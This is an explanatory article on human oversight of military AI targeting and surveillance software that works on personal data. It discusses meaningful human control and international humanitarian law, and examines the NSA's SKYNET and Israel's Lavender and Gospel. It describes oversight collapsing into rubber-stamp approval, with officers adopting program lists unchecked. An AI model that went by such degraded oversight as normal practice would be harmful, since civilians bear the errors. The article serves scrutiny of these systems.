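# Human oversight and override of AI decisions involving personal data in military use

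## Automated decisions about people in war, and what it means to evaluate, override and halt them

Armed forces use software to help them decide whom to attack, detain, turn back or watch. The software works on personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including what a program infers about them. Human oversight of these decisions means that a trained person can evaluate the software's output, override it, and halt what follows from it. Hardly anyone argues for leaving people out altogether, but there is dispute over what the person must know, how much time they need, and whether their refusal has any effect.

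Most of the data come from people's everyday lives. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate from states to protect people in armed conflict. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (2025) mentions satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals as inputs. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) adds communications, audio signals and biometric data (measurements of the body, such as of the face or fingerprints).

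### From a phone record to a strike or an arrest

In a hypothetical example, a man drives a delivery van in a town where an army is fighting an armed group.

1. An intelligence unit collects data. It records which masts his phone connects to and which numbers he calls, and a checkpoint camera photographs his face. A person can already evaluate something here, by asking whether the phone is really his.
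2. Software fuses the records into one file under his name. If his brother borrows the phone at weekends, the file now describes two men. An analyst who compares the sources may notice.
3. A program scores or matches him. It may compare his movements with those of suspected fighters and give him a number, or compare his photograph with a watchlist. If the program flags him and he has nothing to do with the armed group, he is a false positive. The people who run the program can change the score at which it raises a flag, test samples of its output, or halt it for everyone.
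4. An operator sees the result on a screen: a name, a photograph, a score, perhaps a recommendation. A recommendation to attack him is a target nomination, a proposal that nobody has yet approved. Most evaluation takes place here, if it takes place at all.
5. An officer approves the recommendation or overrides it.
6. Soldiers or a weapon act on it. The outcome may be a strike, an arrest, a refusal to let the van through, or an order to keep watching the driver. A commander may still be able to halt a strike before the weapon lands, and can release a prisoner later.

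Nadibaidze and colleagues describe designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets as steps that usually run in a cycle. An order to keep watching the driver, for example, sends new data back to the start. Several programs may also contribute to one decision, and the ICRC warns that an error in one of them can cascade through the whole process. The mistake about the shared phone may therefore have occurred three programs before the driver's name reaches an officer.

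The outcomes differ widely in how far they can be corrected later. A strike is irreversible. Release ends a detention but doesn't give back the lost weeks. A driver whom soldiers turn away at a checkpoint knows about it and can complain, but a driver under surveillance usually doesn't know, so only the people who made the error are in a position to find it.

### Three separate powers

Evaluating an output means testing it against evidence and context before acting on it. An officer might ask which records produced the driver's score and learn that he delivers bread to a house where two suspects live. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, recorded a panel in The Hague at which Neil Davison of the ICRC said that users should cross-check the output against other information, know the system's limits from earlier testing, and have time to deliberate. Evaluation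 does not itself change a decision, and an analyst who is quite sure that the driver is harmless may lack the rank to change it.

To override an output is to replace it with a human decision in a particular case, as when the officer strikes the driver off the list. An officer can also override the program by ordering the arrest of someone it scored as harmless, so a right to override does not by itself favour the person under suspicion.

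Halting can mean stopping a single action or taking a whole system out of use. A commander can stop an action under way by calling back a patrol or diverting a missile. Taking the system out of use affects everyone it would have gone on to flag. Different people often make that decision, because an operator on a night shift can rarely switch off software that an entire headquarters relies on.

The difference between overriding a decision and halting the program matters most when a mistake repeats. Suppose the program treats frequent short stops at many houses as suspicious. An officer who clears a bread delivery driver corrects only that driver's file. A postman and a district nurse are still flagged for the same reason, and each depends on an officer noticing the mistake again, until someone with the authority repairs the program or takes it out of use.

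### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

The software in the driver's case is a decision support system, which analyses data and gives a human a score, match, prediction or recommendation to act on. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Diplomats have spent far more time on autonomous weapons than on decision support systems.

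Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared the two kinds of system for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. An autonomous weapon operates only while forces carry out an attack, whereas support systems can also help staff draw up the target list beforehand and assess the damage afterwards. People who use an autonomous weapon decide in general terms and in advance, for example that it may attack a certain type of vehicle, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever its sensors detect. The user of a support system decides about a particular person at a particular time. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter therefore attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by a support system leads to harm only if a human believes the output and acts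 on it.

Engineers and lawyers often describe the human's role in relation to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in. The human's role can change even when the machine stays the same. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air defence missile. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. They conclude that a system's category can depend on its settings, the rules of engagement and the chain of command as much as on anything built into the machine.

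A support system can therefore become automatic without any change to its software. Suppose an officer must review 600 nominations in a ten-hour shift. With no breaks, that leaves one minute for each, which is enough to read a summary but not to call anyone who knows the town. If the officer approves 599, removing the officer would change only one outcome. Blanchard and Bruun call such a system a *de facto* autonomous weapon, because the operator has only nominal oversight and passively approves its recommendations. They blame speed and excessive trust in the machine, and add that a direct connection to a weapon can shorten the process further, as in some experimental programmes where the software can cue a weapon automatically for its user. The ICRC uses the older phrase "rubber stamp" for this kind of approval.

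A high approval rate does not prove the charge, because a careful officer reviewing an accurate program would also approve most of its output. To tell careful review from the kind alleged, one needs to know whether the officer would have caught a wrong nomination, which depends on what they saw, how long they looked and what they could have checked. The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza as suspected fighters, is largely about such details.

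Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject that output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. An officer who rejects every recommendation is no better a check than one who accepts them all, but in war the worry has mostly been about automation bias, which the ICRC considers more pronounced under pressure and stress. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, describes how an officer can miss an error. Software that looks for threats in the way people walk may flag a civilian with a disability because its training data contained few people who walk that way. If the officer also finds the walk odd, they are likely to miss the mistake because the output matches their own hunch.

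For such reasons, Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support", which presupposes that the software strengthens the human role. Software can do this, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed tools may reduce civilian harm. It notes that some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, and suggests building tools designed to recognise civilians and alert troops to their presence. The ICRC objects to software that displaces the human judgement it was meant to inform.

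### Meaningful human control

Human control that is more than a rubber stamp is usually called meaningful human control. It requires that people have the information, time, ability and authority to decide, beyond giving formal approval. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British group that works on the law of weapons, which campaigned for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", wording the group says it coined (Article 36, 2016).

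A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as lawful so long as the system properly assessed the relevant legal principles. But in March 2013 a junior defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36 responded to this gap in British policy in *Killer Robots* (2013), arguing that someone always sets some of a mission's parameters, so a promise of "human control" excludes very little unless it is defined further.

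The group then listed the requirements for control over an attack. The operator and the planners must know about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The paper was about weapons, but the requirement to give a reason for a suggested target applies almost unchanged to decision support, where the officer needs to know why the bread driver was suggested.

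Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo to diplomats in Geneva that November, explained why having a person in or on the loop is not enough: that person might press a fire button every time a light comes on and know nothing else. The memo also introduced the idea of a proxy indicator, a measurable feature that stands in for "valid target". Engine heat can stand in for an armoured vehicle, but tractors, lorries and school buses also have hot engines. The memo suggested that the proxy for people might be biometric data. A behavioural score is a proxy in the same sense. For weapons, Article 36 proposed keeping the area small and the time short, so that a commander would know what else might be hit and could suspend or cancel the attack if necessary.

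The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread quickly. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people had begun to drop the last three words, which left it unclear whether humans were to control the weapon, some of its functions or each attack. United States policy on autonomous weapons uses a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets the human role vary with the system and its use. How to word the human role remains a central question for the draft international text on such weapons.

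Klaudia Klonowska of the Asser Institute also objected to the idea itself, arguing at the panel in The Hague that Woodcock recorded that "control" suits decision support badly. In her view, the word suggests a person who judges independently and stands above the machine, but in practice nobody can separate the software's influence from the user's judgement. It also suggests that control is either present or absent, though a user with five hours works with a system quite differently from a user with one. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that the concept has stayed vague and contested among lawyers.

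Philosophers have tried to define meaningful human control more exactly. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which says that people control their actions when the mechanism producing those actions responds to reasons and is their own. They turned this into two conditions for machines, tracking and tracing.

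Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it. To spell out the part about facts, the authors borrowed a test that Robert Nozick had devised for knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at a target, and let M be the method a soldier uses to find out. M tracks P if two things hold:

- if P were false, M would not indicate P;
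- if P were true, M would indicate P.

The "would" matters because a good record so far is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow. Most of its wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A program that has learned to identify fighters by their many short stops may be relying on a similar coincidence in its data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not exclude systems that work with probabilities. They accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for a given purpose.

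Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Tracing is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who cannot steer properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. The condition is hard to meet with military software, because the programmer may understand only the software and the officer only the town where it is used. On a strict reading, neither of them then meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult.

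On this account, a person's presence at the moment of attack is neither enough for control nor always necessary, since the relevant reasons may be those of people further back in the chain. Under the same account, following existing military targeting procedures would still not be enough for every future weapon. An acknowledged limit of the idea is that an army can have full, meaningful control over a system and use it for a bad purpose.

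### What the law requires before and during an attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a conflict may fight. The rules that matter most for the driver are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 50, forces must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

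These rules are hard to apply to a numerical score. A score of 80 out of 100 is not certainty, and Article 50 does not specify a number at which doubt ends. In the discussion that Woodcock recorded, Davison called an algorithm's output a "technical proxy" that can assist a legal judgement but is never equivalent to one. Software may detect that a man is carrying a weapon, but whether soldiers may lawfully attack him at that moment depends on his behaviour, on who is nearby and on much else. Davison added that a program trained on a bad practice, such as treating armed men of a certain age in a certain area as targets, has an unlawful rule built into it.

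Article 57 sets out precautions in attack that correspond fairly well to the three powers. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, which is evaluation. They must refrain from launching a disproportionate attack, and if a program has recommended one, this means overriding the recommendation. Halting corresponds to the rule that an attack already decided on or begun "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, has special protection, or cannot be attacked without excessive civilian harm.

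That last rule, the duty to cancel, is the legal basis for the power to halt. It can be fulfilled only if new information reaches a person who is still paying attention and has the authority to act on it, and if the order reaches the patrol or the weapon in time. Diakonia's *Principle of precautions in attack* says that forces cannot rely exclusively on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. A score computed days before an attack is one such earlier estimate. Blanchard and Bruun warn that when autonomous weapons operate for long periods or in changing surroundings, the legal assessment a user made before activation may no longer hold.

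The precautions are also customary law and apply in civil wars as well as wars between states, according to *Principle of precautions*, a page in the legal toolkit of CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. But how much they require is open to argument, because many of them extend only to what is "feasible". The ICRC, in its online casebook, acknowledges that the meaning of the word is often controversial and that the urgency of destroying a target can affect it. Commanders with less time will find fewer precautions feasible, and software that speeds up operations puts more commanders under time pressure.

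Lawyers also disagree about whether a human must do the cancelling. The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide", which Greipl, in the Lieber Institute article, reads as one of the few clear signs in the law of a human decision-maker. The sentence about cancelling contains no such phrase. The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful. A post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous control is human control*, is more permissive, arguing that attackers may in some circumstances meet their obligations by relying on an autonomous system. *Out of the loop*, an article by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, likewise contends that supporters of a ban underestimate how far existing law already controls such weapons. Even on the permissive view, the obligation stays with the attacker. A commander who gives up the ability to call off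 an attack would need good reason to believe that the machine will stop when the law requires it.

The duty to cancel or suspend is also limited to attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary, so it does not cover most of what can happen to the driver. The duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians covers military operations generally. An officer who discovers that the driver only delivers bread must call off the missile strike, but Article 57 does not oblige the officer to release him from detention, let his van through or delete his file. For those, the driver has to rely on other law.

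## Scoring phone users as suspected couriers: the SKYNET programme

In June 2012, analysts at the United States National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, described an experiment in its SKYNET programme on the records of about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. They were looking for couriers who carried messages by hand for al-Qaeda's leaders so that the leaders could avoid using phones. A year earlier, American forces had killed Osama bin Laden in a house that the CIA had found by tracking one of his couriers, partly through patterns in phone calls.

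Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides. The Intercept (2015), an American news site, published them on 8 May with a second set about the same programme. Nearly everything outsiders know about SKYNET comes from those two sets. In *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*, Anwar and Klonowska (2025) note that credible information has been scarce since 2016 and that it is unclear whether the programme has ended.

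### Travel and calling habits as evidence

The analysts used metadata, which shows which number called which, when, for how long and through which mast, but not what was said. The second set of slides, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), names Pakistan's major telephone companies as the source. It also lists questions that analysts wanted to answer, including who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom they called on arrival. The habits counted as suspicious included using a phone very little, only receiving calls, swapping SIM cards or handsets, switching off often, and staying away overnight. Many innocent people do these things. A labourer short of credit may only receive calls, and a cloth trader may spend every other week in Lahore.

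For the courier experiment, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) represents phone users' habits as 80 numerical features per phone, such as how many different masts it had used. The analysts found that couriers travelled more than typical phone users. They stressed that they were looking for "different people using phones in similar ways", rather than working outwards from the contacts of known suspects, which is the traditional method. A man could therefore score highly without ever having called a suspect.

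### Seven couriers and a random forest

The NSA had only seven known couriers' phones to learn from. The analysts first averaged these into one profile and ranked everyone else by how closely they matched it. When they set the threshold to catch half the couriers, the method also flagged 20% of ordinary phones, which would have meant 11 million phones across the country.

A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, performed much better. A decision tree classifies a phone through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it used more than 30 masts last month and then whether it made fewer than two calls a day. The computer works out the questions from examples of couriers and non-couriers. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its examples too closely, so the method builds many trees, each from a random selection of the phones and features. The more trees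 that classify a phone as a courier's, the higher its score.

To test the forest, the analysts trained it on six of the seven phones and checked whether it could pick out the seventh from ordinary phones. They repeated this until each of the seven had been left out once. They drew 100,000 ordinary phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. At the threshold where the forest missed half the couriers, its false positive rate (the share of ordinary phones it flagged) was 0.18%.

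The analysts then looked for more examples by collecting phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added to the training data, the false positive rate fell to 0.008%, but the forest became slightly worse on another measure, which scores how close to the top of the ranking a program places the hidden couriers. The training was also partly circular, because the analysts had selected the new numbers partly by how the phones travelled and then used them to teach the program how couriers travel.

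Both figures are based on very few cases. With only seven couriers, missing one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The 0.008% rate represents eight phones out of the 100,000, and each of those eight stands for 550 across the country. In *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) also considered the method at high risk of overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in the training data that don't hold elsewhere.

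When the analysts ran the program on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest scorers were already "tasked", meaning the agency had selected them for surveillance. A random 500 would have contained 0.64 on average. The analysts took this as a further sign that they were "on the right track", and it does show that the program found the kind of phones that interested the NSA. But 0.64 in 500 implies roughly 70,000 tasked phones in Pakistan, far more than the number of couriers al-Qaeda can have had. The other 479 high scorers might have been undiscovered couriers or mistakes, but the slides present them as discoveries.

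### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide gives the results for phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The highest-scoring of these phones probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera. Later accounts often describe him as the top scorer in the whole country, but the slide's ranking covers only phones that had been to both cities. The analysts had written beside his photograph that he was a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and worked for Al Jazeera.

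Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, covered the wedding of bin Laden's son, and received taped messages for broadcast. A reporter who does this work visits the same cities as a courier and talks to some of the same people. An analyst can't tell from the phone records that he then broadcasts what he has heard.

Anyone who followed Pakistani journalism would have known this. Peter Bergen, an American writer on al-Qaeda who had interviewed bin Laden, had known Zaidan for over a decade and told The Intercept that by this standard any journalist who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect. American forces had also taken papers from bin Laden's house in which he treated Zaidan as an outsider. In 2010 he told his deputies to suggest a date for a documentary that Zaidan was planning, but not to let him interview the family. He also worried that someone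 might hide a tracking chip in a journalist's belongings, and mentioned Zaidan by name. Al Jazeera broadcast the documentary in December 2011, six months before the date on the slides.

It is less clear that the program itself made a mistake. Hosni and Vulpiani point out that Zaidan certainly was "linked" to al-Qaeda, because he met its leaders, and that a classifier probably cannot distinguish such contact from taking part in the group's aims. If the NSA wanted people whose movements might lead to bin Laden's circle, he was a reasonable result. The label "member" also doesn't seem to have come from the score. Zaidan already had a number on a terrorism watchlist, so The Intercept inferred that the government had an earlier file on him. The slides don't show what that file was based on.

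The analysts knew Zaidan's profession, since they had typed it on the slide, but they did not understand, or disregarded, what the job involves. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2015), in *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan*, warned that treating newsgathering as evidence of terrorism could deter reporting in a country where journalists routinely interview militants. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan said he feared for his safety, partly because someone else might now kill him and let America take the blame.

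### Whether a score ever led to a strike

In early 2016, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup published an article in Ars Technica, a technology magazine, under a headline suggesting that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. They opened by quoting Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA: "we kill people based on metadata."

Critics answered that the article had mistaken an experiment for a working system. A courier is more useful alive, because he may lead his pursuers to whoever sent him, so a list of probable couriers would be a poor basis for choosing people to kill. The analysts called their findings preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done. The second set of slides lists the courier models as one of about a dozen kinds of analysis.

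The critics are right that nobody has published evidence that SKYNET scores led to thousands of deaths, or even to one. A connection is still possible, because American forces used phone metadata to find people for drone strikes, according to other documents from Snowden, and a suspected courier under surveillance might later have become a target himself. Anwar and Klonowska write that some people on the list faced drone attacks, but they relied mostly on The Intercept's report and the leaked slides, neither of which identifies such a case.

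Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five bombings in Syria, sued the government, believing they were both on its "kill list". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018), the judge let Zaidan cite the leaked slides but dismissed his claim, because a person in an intelligence database is not necessarily on a list of people to kill. Zaidan had not pointed to any strike on anyone SKYNET had listed. Kareem's claim did not depend on SKYNET and was allowed to proceed, but an appeals court later dismissed it for lack of standing (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). Neither decision settles whether the scores played a part in any attack. The decisions do suggest that it is hard for someone outside the government to have such a score evaluated,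 since he must first plausibly show that he is on a secret list.

### The base-rate arithmetic

Couriers are so rare that even at a false positive rate of 0.008%, the people wrongly flagged can outnumber them. Hosni and Vulpiani remark that this rate would be exceptionally good for a spam filter, but what it means in practice depends on the base rate, the share of the population who are couriers.

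With a false positive rate of 0.18%, the program would wrongly flag 99,000 of the 55 million phone identities. With a rate of 0.008%, it would wrongly flag 4,400. The number of people would differ, because some people own several phones and some families share one. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, which is probably a high estimate, the program would flag 500 and miss the other half.

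| | At 0.18% | At 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phones flagged | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Couriers flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Couriers as a share of all flagged | 0.5% | 10% |
| Ordinary phones still flagged after review | 9,900 | 440 |
| Couriers still flagged after review | 475 | 475 |
| Couriers as a share of those still flagged | 4.6% | 52% |

The last three rows add a very good human reviewer, who clears 90% of the false positives and keeps 95% of the real couriers. Even so, nearly half of the people still flagged are innocent in the better case, and more than 95% are in the worse case. The reviewer also cannot find the 500 couriers the program missed, because their files are never sent for review.

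The result depends on the guess about the number of couriers. If there were only 100, couriers would make up about 1% of those flagged at the lower rate, and about 10% after the same review. Nothing in the slides suggests that the NSA ever acted on everyone above the threshold. The analysts looked at the top 500, where the proportion of couriers may have been higher. The 99,000 and the 4,400 are therefore estimates of what the program would do if someone used it to sort the whole country, not counts of people harmed.

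The same problem arises wherever software screens a large population for something rare. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) cites an estimate that the European Union's screening of air passengers would produce 500,000 false positives a year at 99.9% accuracy. Removing bias from the system would not change this. The problem also matters for the error rate reported for Lavender and for false matches in face recognition.

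### Why a check needs independent evidence

The reviewer's contribution is easier to see in terms of odds. With 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones, the odds that a given phone belongs to a courier are about 1 to 55,000. Each check multiplies the odds by a factor:

factor = share of couriers who pass ÷ share of non-couriers who pass

At its better setting, the program flags 50% of couriers and 0.008% of other people. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that someone is a courier by 0.5 ÷ 0.00008, or 6,250, which raises them to about 1 to 9. The reviewer then lets through 95% of the flagged couriers and 10% of the other people flagged, which multiplies the odds by 9.5 and makes them slightly better than even.

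The second multiplication is valid only if the reviewer can still clear 90% of the non-couriers the program has flagged. The program flagged these people because their travel and calls resemble a courier's, so they are not a random sample of Pakistanis. An analyst could easily clear an ordinary shopkeeper, but would find it much harder to clear one of the few who travel between Peshawar and Lahore and keep switching off their phones. If the analyst sees only the travel and call records, these people will look suspicious for the same reason the program flagged them.

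If such an analyst clears only 30% of the false positives and still keeps 95% of the couriers, the factor drops from 9.5 to about 1.4. In the better case, 3,080 ordinary phones remain alongside the 475 couriers, so couriers make up 13% of the total, up from 10% before the review.

SKYNET did have a human reviewer. One of the NSA's slides calls for a "human in the loop" to analyse travel reports, evaluate them and set priorities. Suggested questions included whether the phones regularly met others at their destination and whether a travelling companion's phone made any calls. Other steps included looking for shared contacts and comparing the results with known suspects. Some of this went beyond the 80 features, and a careful analyst might have noticed, for example, that two people were sharing a handset. But nearly all of it was phone data, and Zaidan would have looked suspicious because his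 work included meeting wanted men. His existing watchlist entry could have made matters worse, because an analyst might have taken the entry and the score as independent signs of guilt when both may have come from the same interviews.

Evidence is usefully independent of the program if it can be right when the program is wrong. For Zaidan, such evidence included his broadcasts, his book about bin Laden, and the opinion of anyone who knew the Islamabad press corps. He told The Intercept, "I am living in Islamabad, you can come ask for me anytime." But at half an hour per file, checking 4,400 files would take 2,200 hours, more than a year's work for one analyst, and checking 99,000 would take almost 50,000 hours.

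## Scoring people as suspected fighters: Lavender in Gaza

Nobody has publicly tied a SKYNET score to a particular strike. But Israeli intelligence officers have described bombing people because a program called Lavender had scored them as likely members of an armed group. Abraham (2024) reported the accounts of six such officers in *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and Local Call, its Hebrew-language partner. The Israeli military denies much of what they said.

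On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Before then, the officers said, a "human target" meant a senior commander, whom the army was allowed to kill at home even with his family around him. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of his role, find his address and find out when he was home. These checks were slow, but there were only a few dozen such men. After the attack, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank. It did not know who most of the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

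### People and buildings

Lavender lists people, while a second program, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other objects as targets. A Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, published in December 2024, describes an algorithm that searches satellite photographs for a fabric Hamas fighters used to hide the digging for buried rockets. If a proposal passes an analyst's vetting, a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", the army's store of targets.

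Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures count targets nominated and do not show a matching rise in strikes.

The two programs overlap. Human Rights Watch (2024) counts the family homes of suspected militants among the Gospel's targets, and the Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from other algorithms.

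### From surveillance data to a strike

According to the officers, the process for a suspected junior member in the first weeks of the war ran roughly like this:

1. Israeli intelligence collected data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents through mass surveillance.
2. Lavender gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned which characteristics known members shared, and it looked for the same characteristics in everyone else.
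3. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.
4. This produced a list, which at its longest held about 37,000 people.
5. An officer checked each person, sometimes for about 20 seconds and only to confirm that he was a man.
6. Tracking programs watched for him to come home. One of them, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when he arrived, and an officer marked the house for bombing.
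7. If the expected number of civilian deaths was within the permitted limit, aircraft bombed the house, usually at night. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior members, to save the expensive ones.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with the tracking function of "Where's Daddy?", but could not confirm any other technical details.

Lavender began as an aid to analysts. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the program had picked someone. Abraham writes that officers essentially had to treat its choice as an order.

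A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that commanders shouted for more targets, and that the army lowered the threshold and attacked people with lower scores on days when it had too few. At times the list included police officers and civil defence workers. A lower threshold also adds people whose classification is less certain. If the program were right about 97% of the highest scorers but only 70% of those just below the old threshold, adding 10,000 people from the lower group would add 3,000 mistakes. The 90% accuracy rate from the earlier sample would then no longer describe the list.

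One officer said the army would accept killing 20 civilians along with a junior member, and another said 15. The army several times accepted killing more than 100 civilians along with a battalion or brigade commander.

The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior members stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said that everyone on Lavender's list went into the tracking programs a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If the first officer is right, the mass strikes ended at about the time the army gave the list general approval, and strikes based on unchecked output killed far fewer people than the length of the list suggests.

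### The military's reply

The military calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" in a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denies that the database is a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It says that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's further restrictions, and that commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. It also says that most of the munitions it uses are precision-guided, and that aircraft dropping unguided bombs use onboard systems to calculate the release point. The military "outright rejects" the claim that it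 had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

In June 2024 the military said publicly that analysts must investigate the Gospel's suggestions independently and then obtain an authorised officer's approval. It told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made a human-led process more accurate.

This reply has a reasonable argument behind it. Members of a group's military wing can be lawful targets even at home, and the officers themselves said that Hamas runs tunnels under hospitals and schools. Software that combines scattered records can also prevent mistakes, for example by showing an analyst that a suspect's phone now belongs to his brother. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. No published error rate exists for analysts working without the program, so it is impossible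 to say whether the program's 10% error rate was worse than theirs would have been.

Much of the statement describes what the directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so to that extent both accounts can be true. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the two accounts partly consistent and asks what happens after the machine's initial screening.

The denial about prediction is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The slides showed a program that learned the features of known Hamas members and rated other Palestinians by their resemblance to them. The speaker said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, but stressed that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch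 believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, but even if the Lavender database is separate, the unit had a program that scored people.

### What an officer can verify in 20 seconds

Ten per cent of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. That is 3,700 people, or about 0.16% of Gaza's population. Unlike SKYNET's false positive rates, the 10% is a share of the people marked, so it already reflects how rare fighters are in the population. It is not known how many of the 3,700 the air force attacked.

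The figure is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the full list could contain anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000 errors. The staff were also checking for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and also had a military wing. A source who had worked with the data scientists said they trained the program partly on data about civil defence workers and Internal Security Ministry employees, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they may have counted rescue workers as correctly identified.

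Reviewing all 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. The Post reports longer vetting times, from three minutes to five hours per target, and a staff of about 300 soldiers at the targeting centre early in the war.

| Time per person | Total for 37,000 people | If 300 soldiers share the work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes each |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6 hours each |
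| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 62 hours each |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours each |

Spending half an hour reviewing each person on the list would have taken the 300 soldiers about eight eight-hour shifts each. Not all of them were analysts, and they also had to vet the Gospel's proposals. With 100 analysts, it would have taken 23 shifts each. That workload would have been heavy but feasible in a war, and it arose because the army had decided to target every junior member.

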